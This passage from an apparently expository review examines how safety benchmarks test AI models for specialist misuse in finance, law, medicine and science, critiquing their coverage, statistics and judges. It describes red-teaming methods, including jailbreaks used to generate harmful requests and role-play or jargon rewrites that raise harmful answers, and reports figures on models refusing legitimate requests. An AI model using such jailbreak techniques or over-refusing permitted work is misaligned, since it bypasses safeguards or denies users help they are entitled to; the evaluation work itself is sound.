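GPT-5-mini judged the results, using a written description of safe and unsafe behaviour for each task. As a check, Zhou and colleagues had three models judge the same three agents. The judges put Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate at 22, 28 and 24 percent, GPT-5-mini's at 56, 64 and 58, and Gemini 3 Flash's at 67, 70 and 68. All three judges ranked the agents in the same order, but this does not show that a pharmacist or a lawyer would agree with them. The judge also had instructions to count an unfinished task as safe, so an agent too weak to do the work can get a good score.

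| Sector | Tasks | Mean unsafe rate, eight models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 33 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| Wholesale | 31 | 58% | 35% | 45% | 58% |
| Manufacturing | 31 | 56% | 39% | 45% | 65% |
| Retail | 31 | 56% | 16% | 26% | 68% |
| Information | 24 | 54% | 8% | 29% | 75% |
| Health care and social assistance | 25 | 53% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
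| Real estate | 43 | 53% | 19% | 30% | 65% |
| Finance | 22 | 45% | 14% | 23% | 91% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 35 | 39% | 14% | 26% | 49% |
| All | 275 | 53% | 22% | 33% | 67% |

The means in the table are simple averages of the eight models' rates. The sector averages that Zhou and colleagues report differ from these by up to 4.5 points and do not match their own model-by-model figures.

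### How little a small cell can show

Zhou and colleagues say that SafePro covers 51 occupations and credit GDPval for most of them. GDPval has 44, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a later study that extends it, also has 44. The other seven may come from the 80 new tasks. SafePro averages 5.4 tasks per occupation if it covers 51, and 6.3 if it covers 44.

Even a whole sector is small. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate of 23 percent in finance comes from five failures in 22 tasks. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ tasks, the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as

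$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $\hat p = 5/22$ and $n = 22$, the interval runs from 10 to 43 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed three of the finance tasks, which gives an interval of 5 to 33 percent. The two intervals overlap for most of their range, so the table is weak evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 is the safer of the two models in finance. The true uncertainty is larger than either interval shows, because both treat the 22 tasks as a random sample of harmful finance tasks, when they are just the ones the team thought of.

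Five tasks are too few to give a useful estimate of a model's unsafe rate in a single occupation. If a model refuses all five, its true unsafe rate there could still be as high as 45 percent, because a model that fails 45 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance ($0.55^5$) of passing all five. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, a model would have to pass 59 tasks out of 59, which would require about 2,600 tasks across GDPval's 44 occupations.

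Patwardhan and colleagues selected those 44 occupations from wage data on 831. Within each sector, they chose the ones that have the highest total wages and are mainly digital. This is a sensible way to find valuable work, but it would find the most common or most harmful misuse only if such misuse happens to be concentrated in occupations with high total wages.

All eight models in SafePro's results date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on related tests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of AIR-BENCH 2024, scored each answer from 0 (full help) to 1 (refusal). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.00. Many of the other 12 models scored below 0.10 on advice in heavily regulated industries, the category closest to specialist misuse and one of the two with the lowest scores. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents do harm while carrying out harmless requests. Each agent attempted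 each of the 110 workplace tasks five times, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of tasks with no violation in any attempt.

### Requests written from professional codes

A professional code of conduct is a ready-made list of things that members of the profession must not do. Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, built a test set from three of them: the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals, the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers, and the American Medical Association's principles for doctors. The set has 2,635 harmful requests, of which 911 are in finance, 887 in law and 837 in medicine. (An appendix gives the total as 2,652.)

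Hui and colleagues gave a language model one principle at a time and had it write 15 requests per round that would break that principle. They asked for realistic terms and pressures, fewer than 50 words per request, and equal numbers of direct orders and leading questions. Plain instructions failed more than 40 percent of the time because of the models' safety training, so the researchers used jailbreaks, which are ways around that training, to generate the requests. They did not use jailbreaks when they tested models on the requests. GPT-4o wrote three-quarters of the 1,000 candidate requests in each field, and modified open models wrote the rest.

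Three reviewers then read each candidate request and recorded which principle it broke. A request stayed in the set only if all three judged it harmful. The reviewers had taken degree-level courses in the field and passed an ethics quiz modelled on professional exams, but they did not need a licence to practise. About 91 percent of the candidates were kept in finance, 89 percent in law and 84 percent in medicine. Requiring unanimity makes the labels dependable, but it also removes borderline requests, including some in which one expert may see harm that the other two reviewers miss. Checking the requests and their accompanying model answers cost more than $18,000, or about $7 for each request kept.

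The three fields have similar numbers of requests, but their codes differ greatly in length. Finance has 22 standards, with an average of about 41 requests each; medicine has nine principles, with about 93 each; and law has about 50 rules, with about 17 each. The medical principles are also much broader. One is "legal compliance", while one of the legal rules covers selling a law practice. A test set could cover all nine medical principles and still leave out most kinds of medical misuse. For instance, no principle specifically covers omitting side effects from a drug-trial report.

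Hui and colleagues say they adopted the complete codes, but their table of legal rules omits 3.3 and 3.4. Rule 3.3 concerns honesty towards the court, and rule 3.4 concerns fairness to the opposing side, which includes not hiding or falsifying evidence. Some requests about false evidence may appear under the general rule on misconduct, but the two missing rules are among the first things a legal misuse test should cover.

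Codes also leave out some misuse because they apply only to members of the profession. A company director who misleads the auditors breaks the law but not the auditors' code. Clients, patients and impostors can misuse professional knowledge in ways that a code for practitioners doesn't cover.

Hui and colleagues tested 19 models, using two other models to score each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full help). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the safest. Several models tuned for a profession were among the least safe, including DISC-LawLLM, which often treated an unethical request as an ordinary client's question. People re-scored five models' answers to 25 finance requests, and their scores differed from those of the two scoring models by at most 0.3 points on average, but there was no such check in law or medicine. The tested models are old now, but the result is a reason not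 to use a general safety score for a model that was later tuned for specialist work.

### Requests written from technical terms

The ExpGuard project built its list from specialist vocabulary. Choi and colleagues crawled Wikipedia's pages on finance, medicine and law for terms, removed the names of people, organisations and countries, and had GPT-4o discard terms it classified as unrelated to harm. Three people then voted on the rest, which left 989 financial, 1,012 medical and 645 legal terms. This method can find jargon that someone writing tests for a category such as "fraud" might never think of. Its weakness is that the GPT-4o filter could discard terms whose harmful uses it fails to identify. The list also omits forms of misconduct that have no technical name.

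GPT-4o wrote requests around the terms, and three models from different developers then assigned each request to one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. A request stayed only if at least two models chose the same category, which removed 4.8 percent of the specialist requests. A program then deleted requests with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another request.

The finished dataset has 58,928 items, most of them for training a filter. The test set has 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal items. There are fewer items than terms, and some items are harmless, so many terms cannot have a harmful request in the test. Experts checked only the financial items. These reviewers were colleagues with banking experience, and their labels agreed closely with the models' (chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 for requests). Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the medical and legal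 labels are reliable too, which is plausible but untested.

One of their experiments shows how little general test sets reveal about specialist misuse. They retrained the filter without its specialist examples and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests a filter catches with the share of requests it flags that are harmful. The score for classifying requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3 percent on ExpGuard's own test. The average on six public test sets fell only from 85.7 to 85.1 percent, so an evaluator using those sets alone would have seen little benefit from the specialist examples.

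General filters can miss this kind of harm almost completely. OpenAI's moderation filter, whose labels Choi and colleagues used to pick harmful conversations out of the public chat logs, scored 0.5 percent on ExpGuard's requests, probably because its categories are aimed at harms such as hate and violence. Zhou and colleagues got similar results on SafePro, where Qwen3Guard recognised 11 percent of the harmful instructions and gpt-oss-safeguard, which had a policy written for the purpose, recognised 51 percent.

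### Why broad categories produce repetitive tests

A model told only to "write harmful requests about accounting" will tend to return to a few typical ideas. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a safety filter from the company Astroware AI, argues that this limits coverage, and that narrow subcategories force the model to write about each variety of a harm. How finely the taxonomy divides each field therefore limits how complete the generated set can be.

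An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are $k$ ways to conceal a loss, and the model picks way $j$ with probability $q_j$ each time it writes a request. The expected number of different ways in a set of $n$ requests is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(1 - (1 - q_j)^n\right)$$

Suppose there are 20 ways to misuse a specialist domain. Three of them each account for 30 percent of the requests in a test set, and the other 17 share the remaining 10 percent. A set of 50 requests will contain about seven of the 20 ways, and a set of 100 will contain about 11. An evaluator who lists all 20 and asks for one request on each needs only 20 requests, but someone has to know all 20 ways first.

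HaloGuard's own taxonomy has 46 policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. According to the report, earlier open filters used between nine and 14 categories. Each subcategory also has several styles, such as a direct request or a role-play, which vary the wording without adding new kinds of harm. The developers set a target number of examples for every subcategory and generate more when one falls short. The large total does not guarantee depth in any one profession, since "regulated professional advice" is only one of the 29 harmful-subject policies, and "fraud and social engineering" is another.

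The smaller HaloGuard model has an average F1 score of 90.9 percent on seven public test sets, higher than any other open filter in the comparison. This is weak evidence for the argument about resolution, because the filters also differ in their training data and methods. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. The study generated requests about medical advice and self-harm from a three-level taxonomy, once using only the top two levels and once with all three. Requests generated from all three levels had a higher failure rate across the pooled answers of four models, and the difference was statistically significant.

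This doesn't show that requests from narrower categories cover more kinds of harm, since more specific requests may just be harder to handle. A direct test would be to generate two sets of the same size, one from a coarse taxonomy and one from a fine one, and have experts count the request types in each.

Fine categories are also harder to get right. When Rashid and colleagues had reviewers assess the top two levels of their taxonomy, agreement was at least 90 percent. At the third level, the experts disagreed so much that manual work became impractical, so the team trained a model on 2,576 expert-written examples to produce it. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists related risks, including subcategories with too few examples and inconsistent boundaries between them.

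Instead of dividing the categories further, test developers can keep a record of what the model has already written. *HarmProfile* (2026), which has 57 subcategories of harm, gives the model a memory of earlier rounds and scores each new item for redundancy against earlier ones. This should reduce repetition, but the effect depends on how the score measures similarity. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that generated requests can be far apart by embedding distance and still fall mostly into one category of harm.

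### Professions without a test of their own

Most of the specialist requests in these three test sets concern finance, law and medicine.

| Field | TRIDENT | ExpGuard test set (includes harmless items) | SafePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 911 | 964 | 22 |
| Law | 887 | 540 | Part of professional services (35) |
| Medicine | 837 | 771 | Part of health care and social assistance (25) |
| Accounting | No separate part | No separate part | Part of professional services (35) |
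| Engineering | No separate part | No separate part | Part of professional services (35) and manufacturing (31) |
| Pharmacology | No separate part | No separate part | At least one task for pharmacists |

Finance tests partly cover accounting. The CFA Institute's standards on misrepresentation and record-keeping overlap with an accountant's duties, and ExpGuard's financial terms probably include some accounting vocabulary. But the standards were written for people who manage or recommend investments, and a finance score doesn't show how a model responds to requests about audits or tax records. Engineering is covered even less. The rules against falsifying a load test or a safety inspection appear in none of the three codes behind TRIDENT. If SafePro's average holds, it has five or six tasks for each engineering or accounting occupation on its list. Coverage is similar or worse for surveyors,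 veterinarians, actuaries and most skilled trades.

More misuse tests could be written from documents that regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations already publish. In *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) used such documents to write 480 questions about 116 occupations. For each occupation, they listed trusted websites using O\*NET's information, had a model extract passages, and turned these into questions with traceable sources. ORQA tests whether models know the rules, not whether they help people break them. To test for misuse, an evaluator could turn each rule into a request to violate it, as Hui and colleagues did with professional codes.

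The results also suggest why models would need help with this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 62 percent, and GPT-5.4 answered no questions correctly for actuaries, sheet metal workers or fish and game wardens. A zero is weak evidence about any one occupation, since each had only four questions on average. But a model that doesn't know a rule is poorly suited to writing requests that break it or judging the answers. The automatic quality checks matched human reviewers' decisions on about 67 percent of questions.

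SafePro's method could also cover more occupations, because it needs only realistic work tasks to modify. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 such tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. Together the two collections cover 80 occupations, about a tenth of the 831 in GDPval's wage data.

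## Tests generated from scientific hazard lists

Besides professional codes, evaluators can start from official lists of dangerous things, such as controlled drugs, explosives, infectious diseases and radioactive materials. They pair each entry with something a user might want to do with it.

The main advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to decide what counts as hazardous. A regulator has already decided that, and anyone can compare the test set with the published list. Many lists also grade their entries, and the evaluator can base severity weights on those grades.

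However, hazard lists name dangerous things without specifying the harmful acts they could be used for. They also omit substances that nobody has regulated yet and ordinary ones that are dangerous only in combination. *SciTrace* (2026), a paper on safety reasoning for AI research agents, uses a test set called SciSafetyBench that covers some of the harms these lists miss. Its 360 research and tool-use tasks are divided equally among intentional malice, concealed harm, unintended consequences and risks that develop over several steps of tool use. A list of substances could not supply the last two groups, because the danger comes from how the work unfolds.

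### Thirty thousand questions in one field

Han, Tang and colleagues (2024) built *ChemSafetyBench* from about 1,700 chemicals, most of them from official lists, including Japanese, European and American controls and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They inserted the chemicals' names into more than 500 question templates to make over 30,000 items, about 18 per chemical. The items ask whether a chemical has a certain hazard, what precautions to take when using it, or how to make it.

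The test set covers one field in great depth, but with only three kinds of question. Despite its size, it misses a request for help relabelling hazardous waste to escape disposal rules, which would fit none of the three.

The tested models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. On the yes-or-no questions, even GPT-4o did little better than guessing. In questions about making chemicals, replacing a chemical's common name with a less familiar one increased the share of unsafe answers. A test set therefore needs several names for each entry on the list.

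### How SoSBench turns official lists into requests

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBench*, extended this approach to six fields, with 500 requests in each. They built the set in five steps:

1. Extract hazardous terms from official documents.
2. Add alternative names from reference databases. One well-known explosive had 91 listed synonyms, some of which the team removed.
3. Insert the terms into request templates, some from an older test set and some written by the team.
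4. Have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the requests so that they look innocent to a general reader but harmful to an expert.
5. Send each request to three small models and have a safety filter, LlamaGuard, judge the answers.

The results of the fifth step determine which terms need more work. If $s(p)$ is the number of small models that gave a harmful answer to request $p$, the coverage level of a term $t$ is

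$$c(t) = \max_{p \text{ containing } t} s(p)$$

The program writes requests for a term until one gets harmful answers from all three models or the program reaches a set number of rounds. This spreads the effort across the list, but "coverage" here means that a request got harmful answers from weak models.

Jiang and colleagues exclude a term if none of the small models gives a harmful answer to any version of the request. They reason that stronger models would either refuse or not know the answer. But a stronger model may well know things that a small one doesn't, so this filter could remove the most specialised entries, which matter most for testing the long tail.

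| Field | Main sources of terms | GPT-5 unsafe rate | GPT-4.1 unsafe rate | DeepSeek-R1 unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Fire-safety standard | 12% | 31% | 83% |
| Biology | US quarantine rules and an international list of infectious diseases | 11% | 37% | 81% |
| Medicine | International classification of physical illnesses | 33% | 57% | 81% |
| Pharmacology | US lists of misused and controlled drugs | 42% | 85% | 96% |
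| Physics | Rules on radioactive material, and US weapons and export laws | 10% | 41% | 87% |
| Psychology | Two classifications of mental disorders | 14% | 50% | 81% |
| All | | 20% | 50% | 85% |

Pharmacology had the highest unsafe rate for 24 of the 26 general-purpose models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that safety training is weaker in fields that earlier benchmarks neglected. That is plausible, but the pharmacology requests may also involve different kinds of help. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

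The choice of lists also affects what each field contains. The fire-safety standard rates chemicals for health hazards, flammability and instability, but Jiang and colleagues selected chemicals only by flammability and instability. A highly poisonous chemical that neither burns nor explodes easily would not be on their chemistry list. The medical source is a catalogue of illnesses and doesn't establish which acts are harmful, so the misuse, such as promoting a false cure, has to come from the request templates.

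GPT-4.1 rated each request for how hard it is to understand and how hard it is to answer:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 28.0% | 62.2% | 9.8% |
| Answering it | 8.9% | 34.3% | 56.8% |

A request is rated easy to understand if it names the hazard in plain language, medium if it uses technical terms or formulas, and hard if recognising the hazard takes professional knowledge. It is rated hard to answer if answering requires graduate-level expertise or a professional licence. By these ratings, many SoSBench requests take an expert to answer, but few take an expert to recognise as harmful. SoSBench is therefore a weaker test of whether a model can recognise hazards that only an expert would notice, which matters most for requests written in jargon.

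### Why a small subset can agree with the full set

Jiang and colleagues also drew 50 requests at random from each field to make a 300-request version. Models' unsafe rates on the two versions correlate at 0.997, and their rankings correlate at 0.990. The small version can therefore rank models with a tenth of the requests. It provides no evidence of complete coverage, because any request type missing from the full 3,000 is also missing from the 300.

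Random sampling alone would produce almost this much agreement. The unsafe rates of the 26 general-purpose models have a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, while sampling 300 requests typically shifts each rate by about 2.5 points. If those shifts are independent, the expected correlation is about

$$\frac{26}{\sqrt{26^2 + 2.5^2}} \approx 0.995$$

The subset can omit some request types without changing how the models rank. If five of the 500 pharmacology requests belong to one type, a random sample of 50 has about a 59 percent chance of containing none of them. Omitting that type would lower type coverage but barely change the models' overall rates.

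Results within a field are also much less stable. The model o4-mini had an unsafe rate of 46 percent on the full set of medical requests. On the small version, Jiang and colleagues report 20 percent in one experiment and 36 percent in another. With 50 requests, the standard error is about seven points, so sampling could explain the 36 percent but is unlikely to explain the 20 percent. Variation in the answers or the scoring probably contributed too.

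### How SciHazard divides harm into parts

Seven of the 12 disciplines in *SciHazard* involve physical hazards, and the developers could use official lists for those. They extracted 1,548 controlled substances and had language models identify three technical obstacles to misusing each one. They combined each obstacle with four stages of misuse, from acquisition to delivery. This gives 1,548 × 3 × 4 = 18,576 possible combinations. The whole set has 2,400 hazardous questions, so if each question uses one combination, the set covers at most 13 percent of the combinations.

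Economics, law, computer science, psychology and sociology have no comparable lists of substances. To cover harms in these fields, models extracted scenarios from material such as cyberattack reports and studies of financial crises, and experts checked the results. These scenarios have less outside authority than a hazard list because they depend on what people have documented and what the models picked out.

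Each question has a severity level from 1 to 5, based on how strictly the law controls the thing involved and how malicious the request is. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 voted on the level, and human experts settled unclear cases. In a check of 360 questions, experts chose the assigned level 91 percent of the time and never differed from it by more than one level.

The models evidently apply the rule consistently, but the rule assigns higher levels to regulated hazards. An openly malicious request gets level 5 if it involves something strictly controlled, but only level 3 if it involves something unregulated. A new hazard therefore gets a lower level until a regulator lists it.

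The score for an answer is

$$S = H \times R \times \frac{E + N}{8}$$

where $H$ is the question's severity and $R$ is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it answered. $E$ rates how executable the answer is, from 1 to 4, and $N$ rates how much it adds to what is easy to find, also from 1 to 4. For a question of severity 4, an answer with mostly complete instructions ($E = 3$) that are common knowledge ($N = 1$) scores 2.

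To check the scoring, the developers had three doctoral candidates in the relevant field rate each of 173 answers, which took about an hour and a half per answer. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for added risk, but only 0.57 for a single overall rating. Splitting harm into parts therefore seems to help experts agree.

The automated version reached an agreement of 0.77 with the experts' combined scores, compared with 0.41 for the best earlier method using the same judge model. Part of this lead is probably because the experts' combined scores use the same formula as the automated ones, and the earlier methods weren't built for that formula's definition of harm.

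*SciHazard* gives results by model, not by discipline, so they cannot show whether models are less safe in economics or law than in chemistry.

| System | Hazardous requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Mean score, all hazardous requests | Mean score, answered requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 26% | 1.44 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 57% | 0.78 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 23% | 0.97 | 2.33 |
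| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81% | 18% | 0.63 | 3.42 |
| o3 | 82% | 17% | 0.60 | 3.37 |
| WebThinker research agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 0% | 2.52 | 2.87 |

The models that refused most often gave the most harmful answers when they did respond. The developers conclude that a high refusal rate can hide dangerous behaviour. But o3 answered only 18 percent of the hazardous requests and GPT-5.4 answered 81 percent, so the last column compares answers to different sets of requests.

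The formula also penalises harmless answers. Because $E$ and $N$ cannot fall below 1, any answer that doesn't count as a refusal scores at least a quarter of the question's severity. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.5 for executability and 1.4 for added risk, so much of its score may come from this minimum.

o3's reported mean also doesn't match the formula. Given its averages of 3.23 and 2.05 for the two parts, the mean for answered requests could be at most 3.31, even if every question had severity 5, but the reported mean is 3.37. The scores must involve some scaling or averaging that the formula doesn't include, so they are better for comparing models than for measuring absolute harm. None of these systems is among the newest.

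### When the judge cannot recognise harmful help

A test set can contain a request type and still fail to test it, because the judge may not recognise a harmful answer. If $r_i$ is the share of harmful answers of type $i$ that the judge recognises, the frequency-weighted coverage that remains is

$$\sum_{i \in T} p_i r_i$$

In the invented example with four fields, frequency-weighted coverage was 25 percent. If the judge detects 90 percent of harmful answers in chemistry but only half in engineering, accounting and pharmacology, coverage falls to about 16 percent. False alarms raise the unsafe rate without improving coverage.

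Jiang and colleagues compared several judges with human labels. They labelled 200 answers from each of six models without looking at LlamaGuard's verdicts. LlamaGuard had marked half of these answers unsafe.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with detailed instructions | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| LlamaGuard | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 63.8% | 70.3% |
| WildGuard | 62.0% | 50.9% |
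| OpenAI's moderation filter | 44.2% | 7.9% |

Even the best judge disagreed with the human labels on about one answer in seven. The true error in specialist fields may be higher, because the team discarded answers it was unsure about, and expertise probably matters most for those answers.

An overall score can also hide large differences between fields. When Choi and colleagues tested how well WildGuard classifies responses, its F1 score was 82 percent in finance and 83 percent in law, but 63 percent in medicine.

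In that test, removing the specialist examples from the training data of the paper's own filter lowered its F1 score for responses only from 92.7 to 92.0 percent. This may be because many of the safe responses are plain refusals. A filter can recognise a refusal without understanding the subject, but has more difficulty telling a harmful professional answer from a legitimate one.

Judges can also apply different standards, which is why the unsafe rate changed sharply with the judge in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's crossed evaluation. Some of the strongest disagreements concerned answers that explain how a harmful practice works but give no steps. Some judges treat a substantive explanation as unsafe, while others require usable detail. The same question arises when a model explains how companies conceal losses, information that could help either a fraudster or an auditor.

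The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful detail, gave the most stable unsafe rates across sets of requests. A strict rule makes results more consistent, but it can miss an answer that gives a professional the one fact they lacked. All five scorers use general-purpose models as judges, and the requests concern general harms, so the experiment does not measure how often judges make mistakes in specialist fields.

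In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers to 300 requests about automated decisions and advice in regulated industries, and to 56 requests about violence and other overt harms. The judges agreed 74 percent of the time on whether the English answers to the regulated-industry requests were safe. But most judges called nearly all of these answers safe, and after correction for chance, agreement was −0.04, no better than random, compared with 0.60 for the overt harms.

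One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give it. Without expert labels, the experiment cannot show which judge was right. The difference between the two groups may also exaggerate the effect of subject matter, because most answers about violence were refusals or standard warnings, which are easy to judge.

Comparisons with trained people show that model judges can be too lenient. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the top safety rating to 61 of 88 conversations, while two medically trained annotators gave it to 42 after resolving their disagreements. The annotators had initially agreed on the accuracy of the evidence in only 60 percent of cases, so a single expert's ratings are also an imperfect standard.

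*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automated judging in medicine, warns that a judge from the same family as the tested model may miss the same errors as that model. The test would then show no failures where the model lacks knowledge.

### Giving the judge outside information

Hazard lists can help with judging answers as well as with writing requests. In ChemSafetyBench, GPT-4o first extracts the chemical names from an answer, and a separate tool looks up their official hazard classes. GPT-4o then scores the answer using that information. This helps when the judge doesn't recognise a chemical's name, but looking up single chemicals won't reveal that two ordinary ones are dangerous together, so the judge misses some of the same hazards as the test set.

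The judge in *SciHazard* also searches the web and checks each answer against a list of requirements for a working procedure. To test the judge, the developers changed critical values in harmful answers so the procedures would no longer work. The judge's scores fell by 27 percent, while those of an ordinary model judge barely changed. The extra checking takes six model calls and six to ten searches for each answer.

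## Software-testing measures and whether they predict the failures found

Software engineers, like safety evaluators, can count the faults their tests find but not the ones their tests miss. To judge whether they have tested enough, they often use a coverage criterion, a rule that scores how much of a program a set of tests exercises. Researchers have adapted such criteria to neural networks and, more recently, to safety tests for language models. The scores are useful only if tests with higher coverage also find more failures, and studies disagree about how far this is true.

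### How a fault can hide in fully covered code

The simplest criterion is statement coverage, the share of a program's executable statements that run during at least one test. Suppose a company adds a 5 percent fee to any bill that is at least 30 days late:

```
def total_due(amount, days_late):
    fee = 0
    if days_late > 30:
        fee = amount * 0.05
    return amount + fee
```

A test using a bill of 100 that is 45 days late runs every line and returns the right answer, 105. Statement coverage is 100 percent, but the test misses a fault in the program, which should also charge the fee when a bill is exactly 30 days late. The `>` sign excludes that day.

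A stricter criterion, decision coverage, also requires a test in which the `if` condition is false. A bill that is 10 days late meets this requirement, and the program correctly returns 100. The two tests now reach 100 percent on both criteria without finding the fault. High coverage therefore doesn't show that the code is correct, but low coverage is still informative, because tests cannot find faults in code they never run.

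The same thing can happen with a safety test set. A model may refuse the one request about hiding a loss from auditors and help with the next one, which asks for a different way to hide the loss.

### What could stand in for a line of code

A language model has no direct equivalent of a line of code. The program that runs it performs nearly the same calculations for every request, so a single request on any subject would cover most of the program. Whether the model refuses depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that it learned in training. Researchers have tried three substitutes:

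| Substitute | Counts as covered when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A combination of request features, such as a profession and a type of harm | At least one request has that combination | The evaluator chooses the features, and one combination can hold many request types |
| A neuron, one of the small calculating units in the network | At least one request activates it | Harmless text activates neurons too |
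| A direction in the model's internal state that is associated with harm | At least one request scores high on it | The directions come from examples of harms that the evaluator already knows |

Only the coverage of feature combinations can be measured for any model, because it depends on the requests alone. The other two measures require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models.

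Language models also behave less predictably than most programs, so a few safe answers are weak evidence that a model is safe for a whole combination of features. SafePro's five or six tasks per occupation are similarly weak evidence of safety across an occupation.

### Covering pairs of features

Combinatorial testing describes each test by a few factors, each with a list of possible values. For requests, the factors might be the user's profession, the type of harm and the form of the request. A t-way combination is a choice of values for t of the factors. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a set of data $D$ as

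$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $D^t$ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in $D$ and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones. The method relies on a finding from ordinary software, where interactions among a small number of components cause nearly all failures. If that holds, testers can find most faults by covering every pair or triple of values.

Suppose an evaluator uses four professions, three types of harm and two request forms. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 complete combinations. The number of pairs is 12 (profession and harm) + 8 (profession and form) + 6 (harm and form) = 26. Each request covers three pairs, so a few well-chosen requests go a long way. The table shows a set of 12, one per cell:

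| | Falsifying a record | Hiding a problem | Evading an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Direct | Role-play | Direct |
| Engineer | Role-play | Direct | Role-play |
| Accountant | Direct | Role-play | Direct |
| Pharmacologist | Role-play | Direct | Role-play |

The 12 tests pair every profession with every type of harm, and every row and column contains both request forms, so 2-way coverage is 100 percent. No smaller set could achieve this, because there are 12 pairs of profession and harm and each request covers only one. But 3-way coverage is 50 percent. If a model refuses everything except role-play requests from accountants who want to falsify a record, none of the 12 tests will detect that failure.

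The saving grows quickly with more factors. Ten factors with four values each have more than a million complete combinations but only 720 pairs.

For specialist misuse, the breadth of each cell is a bigger problem than the missing triples, as it was with job families in the occupation audit. A single request about concealing a loss counts as covering the cell "accountant, hiding a problem", even if no request is about concealing a debt or a conflict of interest.

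### ASTRAL's 420 combinations

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to safety tests. Its tool uses three factors: 14 categories of harm from the BeaverTails dataset, six writing styles (such as slang, technical terms and role-play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an authority). These make 420 combinations. The tool can also select a smaller set that covers every pair of values from different factors, which would take only 84 requests. The experiments covered all 420 combinations three times, using 1,260 requests.

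Ugarte and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the requests. They gave it 20 examples per category that had already produced harmful answers. In some versions, they also gave it examples of each style and technique and access to recent news. They sent the requests to seven models, including GPT-4, Mistral and Llama 3. As a baseline, they sent the same models 1,260 requests drawn at random from BeaverTails, 90 per category.

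The version with all the features found 1,126 harmful answers in 8,820 attempts, or 13 percent. For five of the seven models, at least two of the three versions found more than twice as many as the baseline. For the other two, Vicuna and Llama 3, the best version found only 31 percent and 22 percent more. All seven models are now old. GPT-3.5 also judged the answers, and in a check on 706 labelled answers it missed about 9 percent of the harmful ones.

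This doesn't show that higher coverage caused the improvement. The baseline also covers all 14 categories equally, so the two sets differ in style and persuasion, in how recent their subjects are, and in whether their author had seen examples that worked before. Comparing ASTRAL's own three versions is more informative because all of them aimed at the same 420 combinations. Adding examples of the styles and techniques raised Mistral's harmful answers from 267 to 368, and adding news search raised Llama 2's from 21 to 54. The quality of the requests clearly made a large difference at the same nominal coverage.

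The choice of factors also mattered. Role-play and technical terms produced more harmful answers than the other styles, although neither worked well on the two Llama models. No persuasion technique stood out across the models, so including that factor multiplied the number of combinations by five for little apparent gain.

A harmless request can also fill a cell. ASTRAL's published examples include a question about how communities can prevent cruelty to animals and one about disciplining children without abuse. A model should answer both, but each counts as a test of its category. The categories are so broad that all 90 requests under "Financial crime, property crime, theft" could concern burglary.

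### When uncovered combinations do predict errors

Cody and colleagues tested more directly whether feature combinations predict failures, using images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognise upright digits and tested it on the same kind of images rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it shows, whether the digit contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and where it falls on a second network's learned map of the images.

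As the rotation increased, the share of the upright images' value pairs missing from the rotated images rose from zero to 28 percent, while the network's accuracy fell from 99 to 17 percent. Pairs also helped identify difficult images within a single rotation. At 45 degrees, the network recognised 49 percent of images whose pairs all appeared in the upright data, but 18 percent of images with at least one new pair.

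The correlation between coverage and error disappeared in early experiments without the learned map, because rotation barely affects whether a digit has a loop or how dark it is. Similarly, if an evaluator classifies requests by profession and harm, but a model's failures depend mainly on something else, such as how unfamiliar the jargon is, coverage of professions and harms will not predict those failures.

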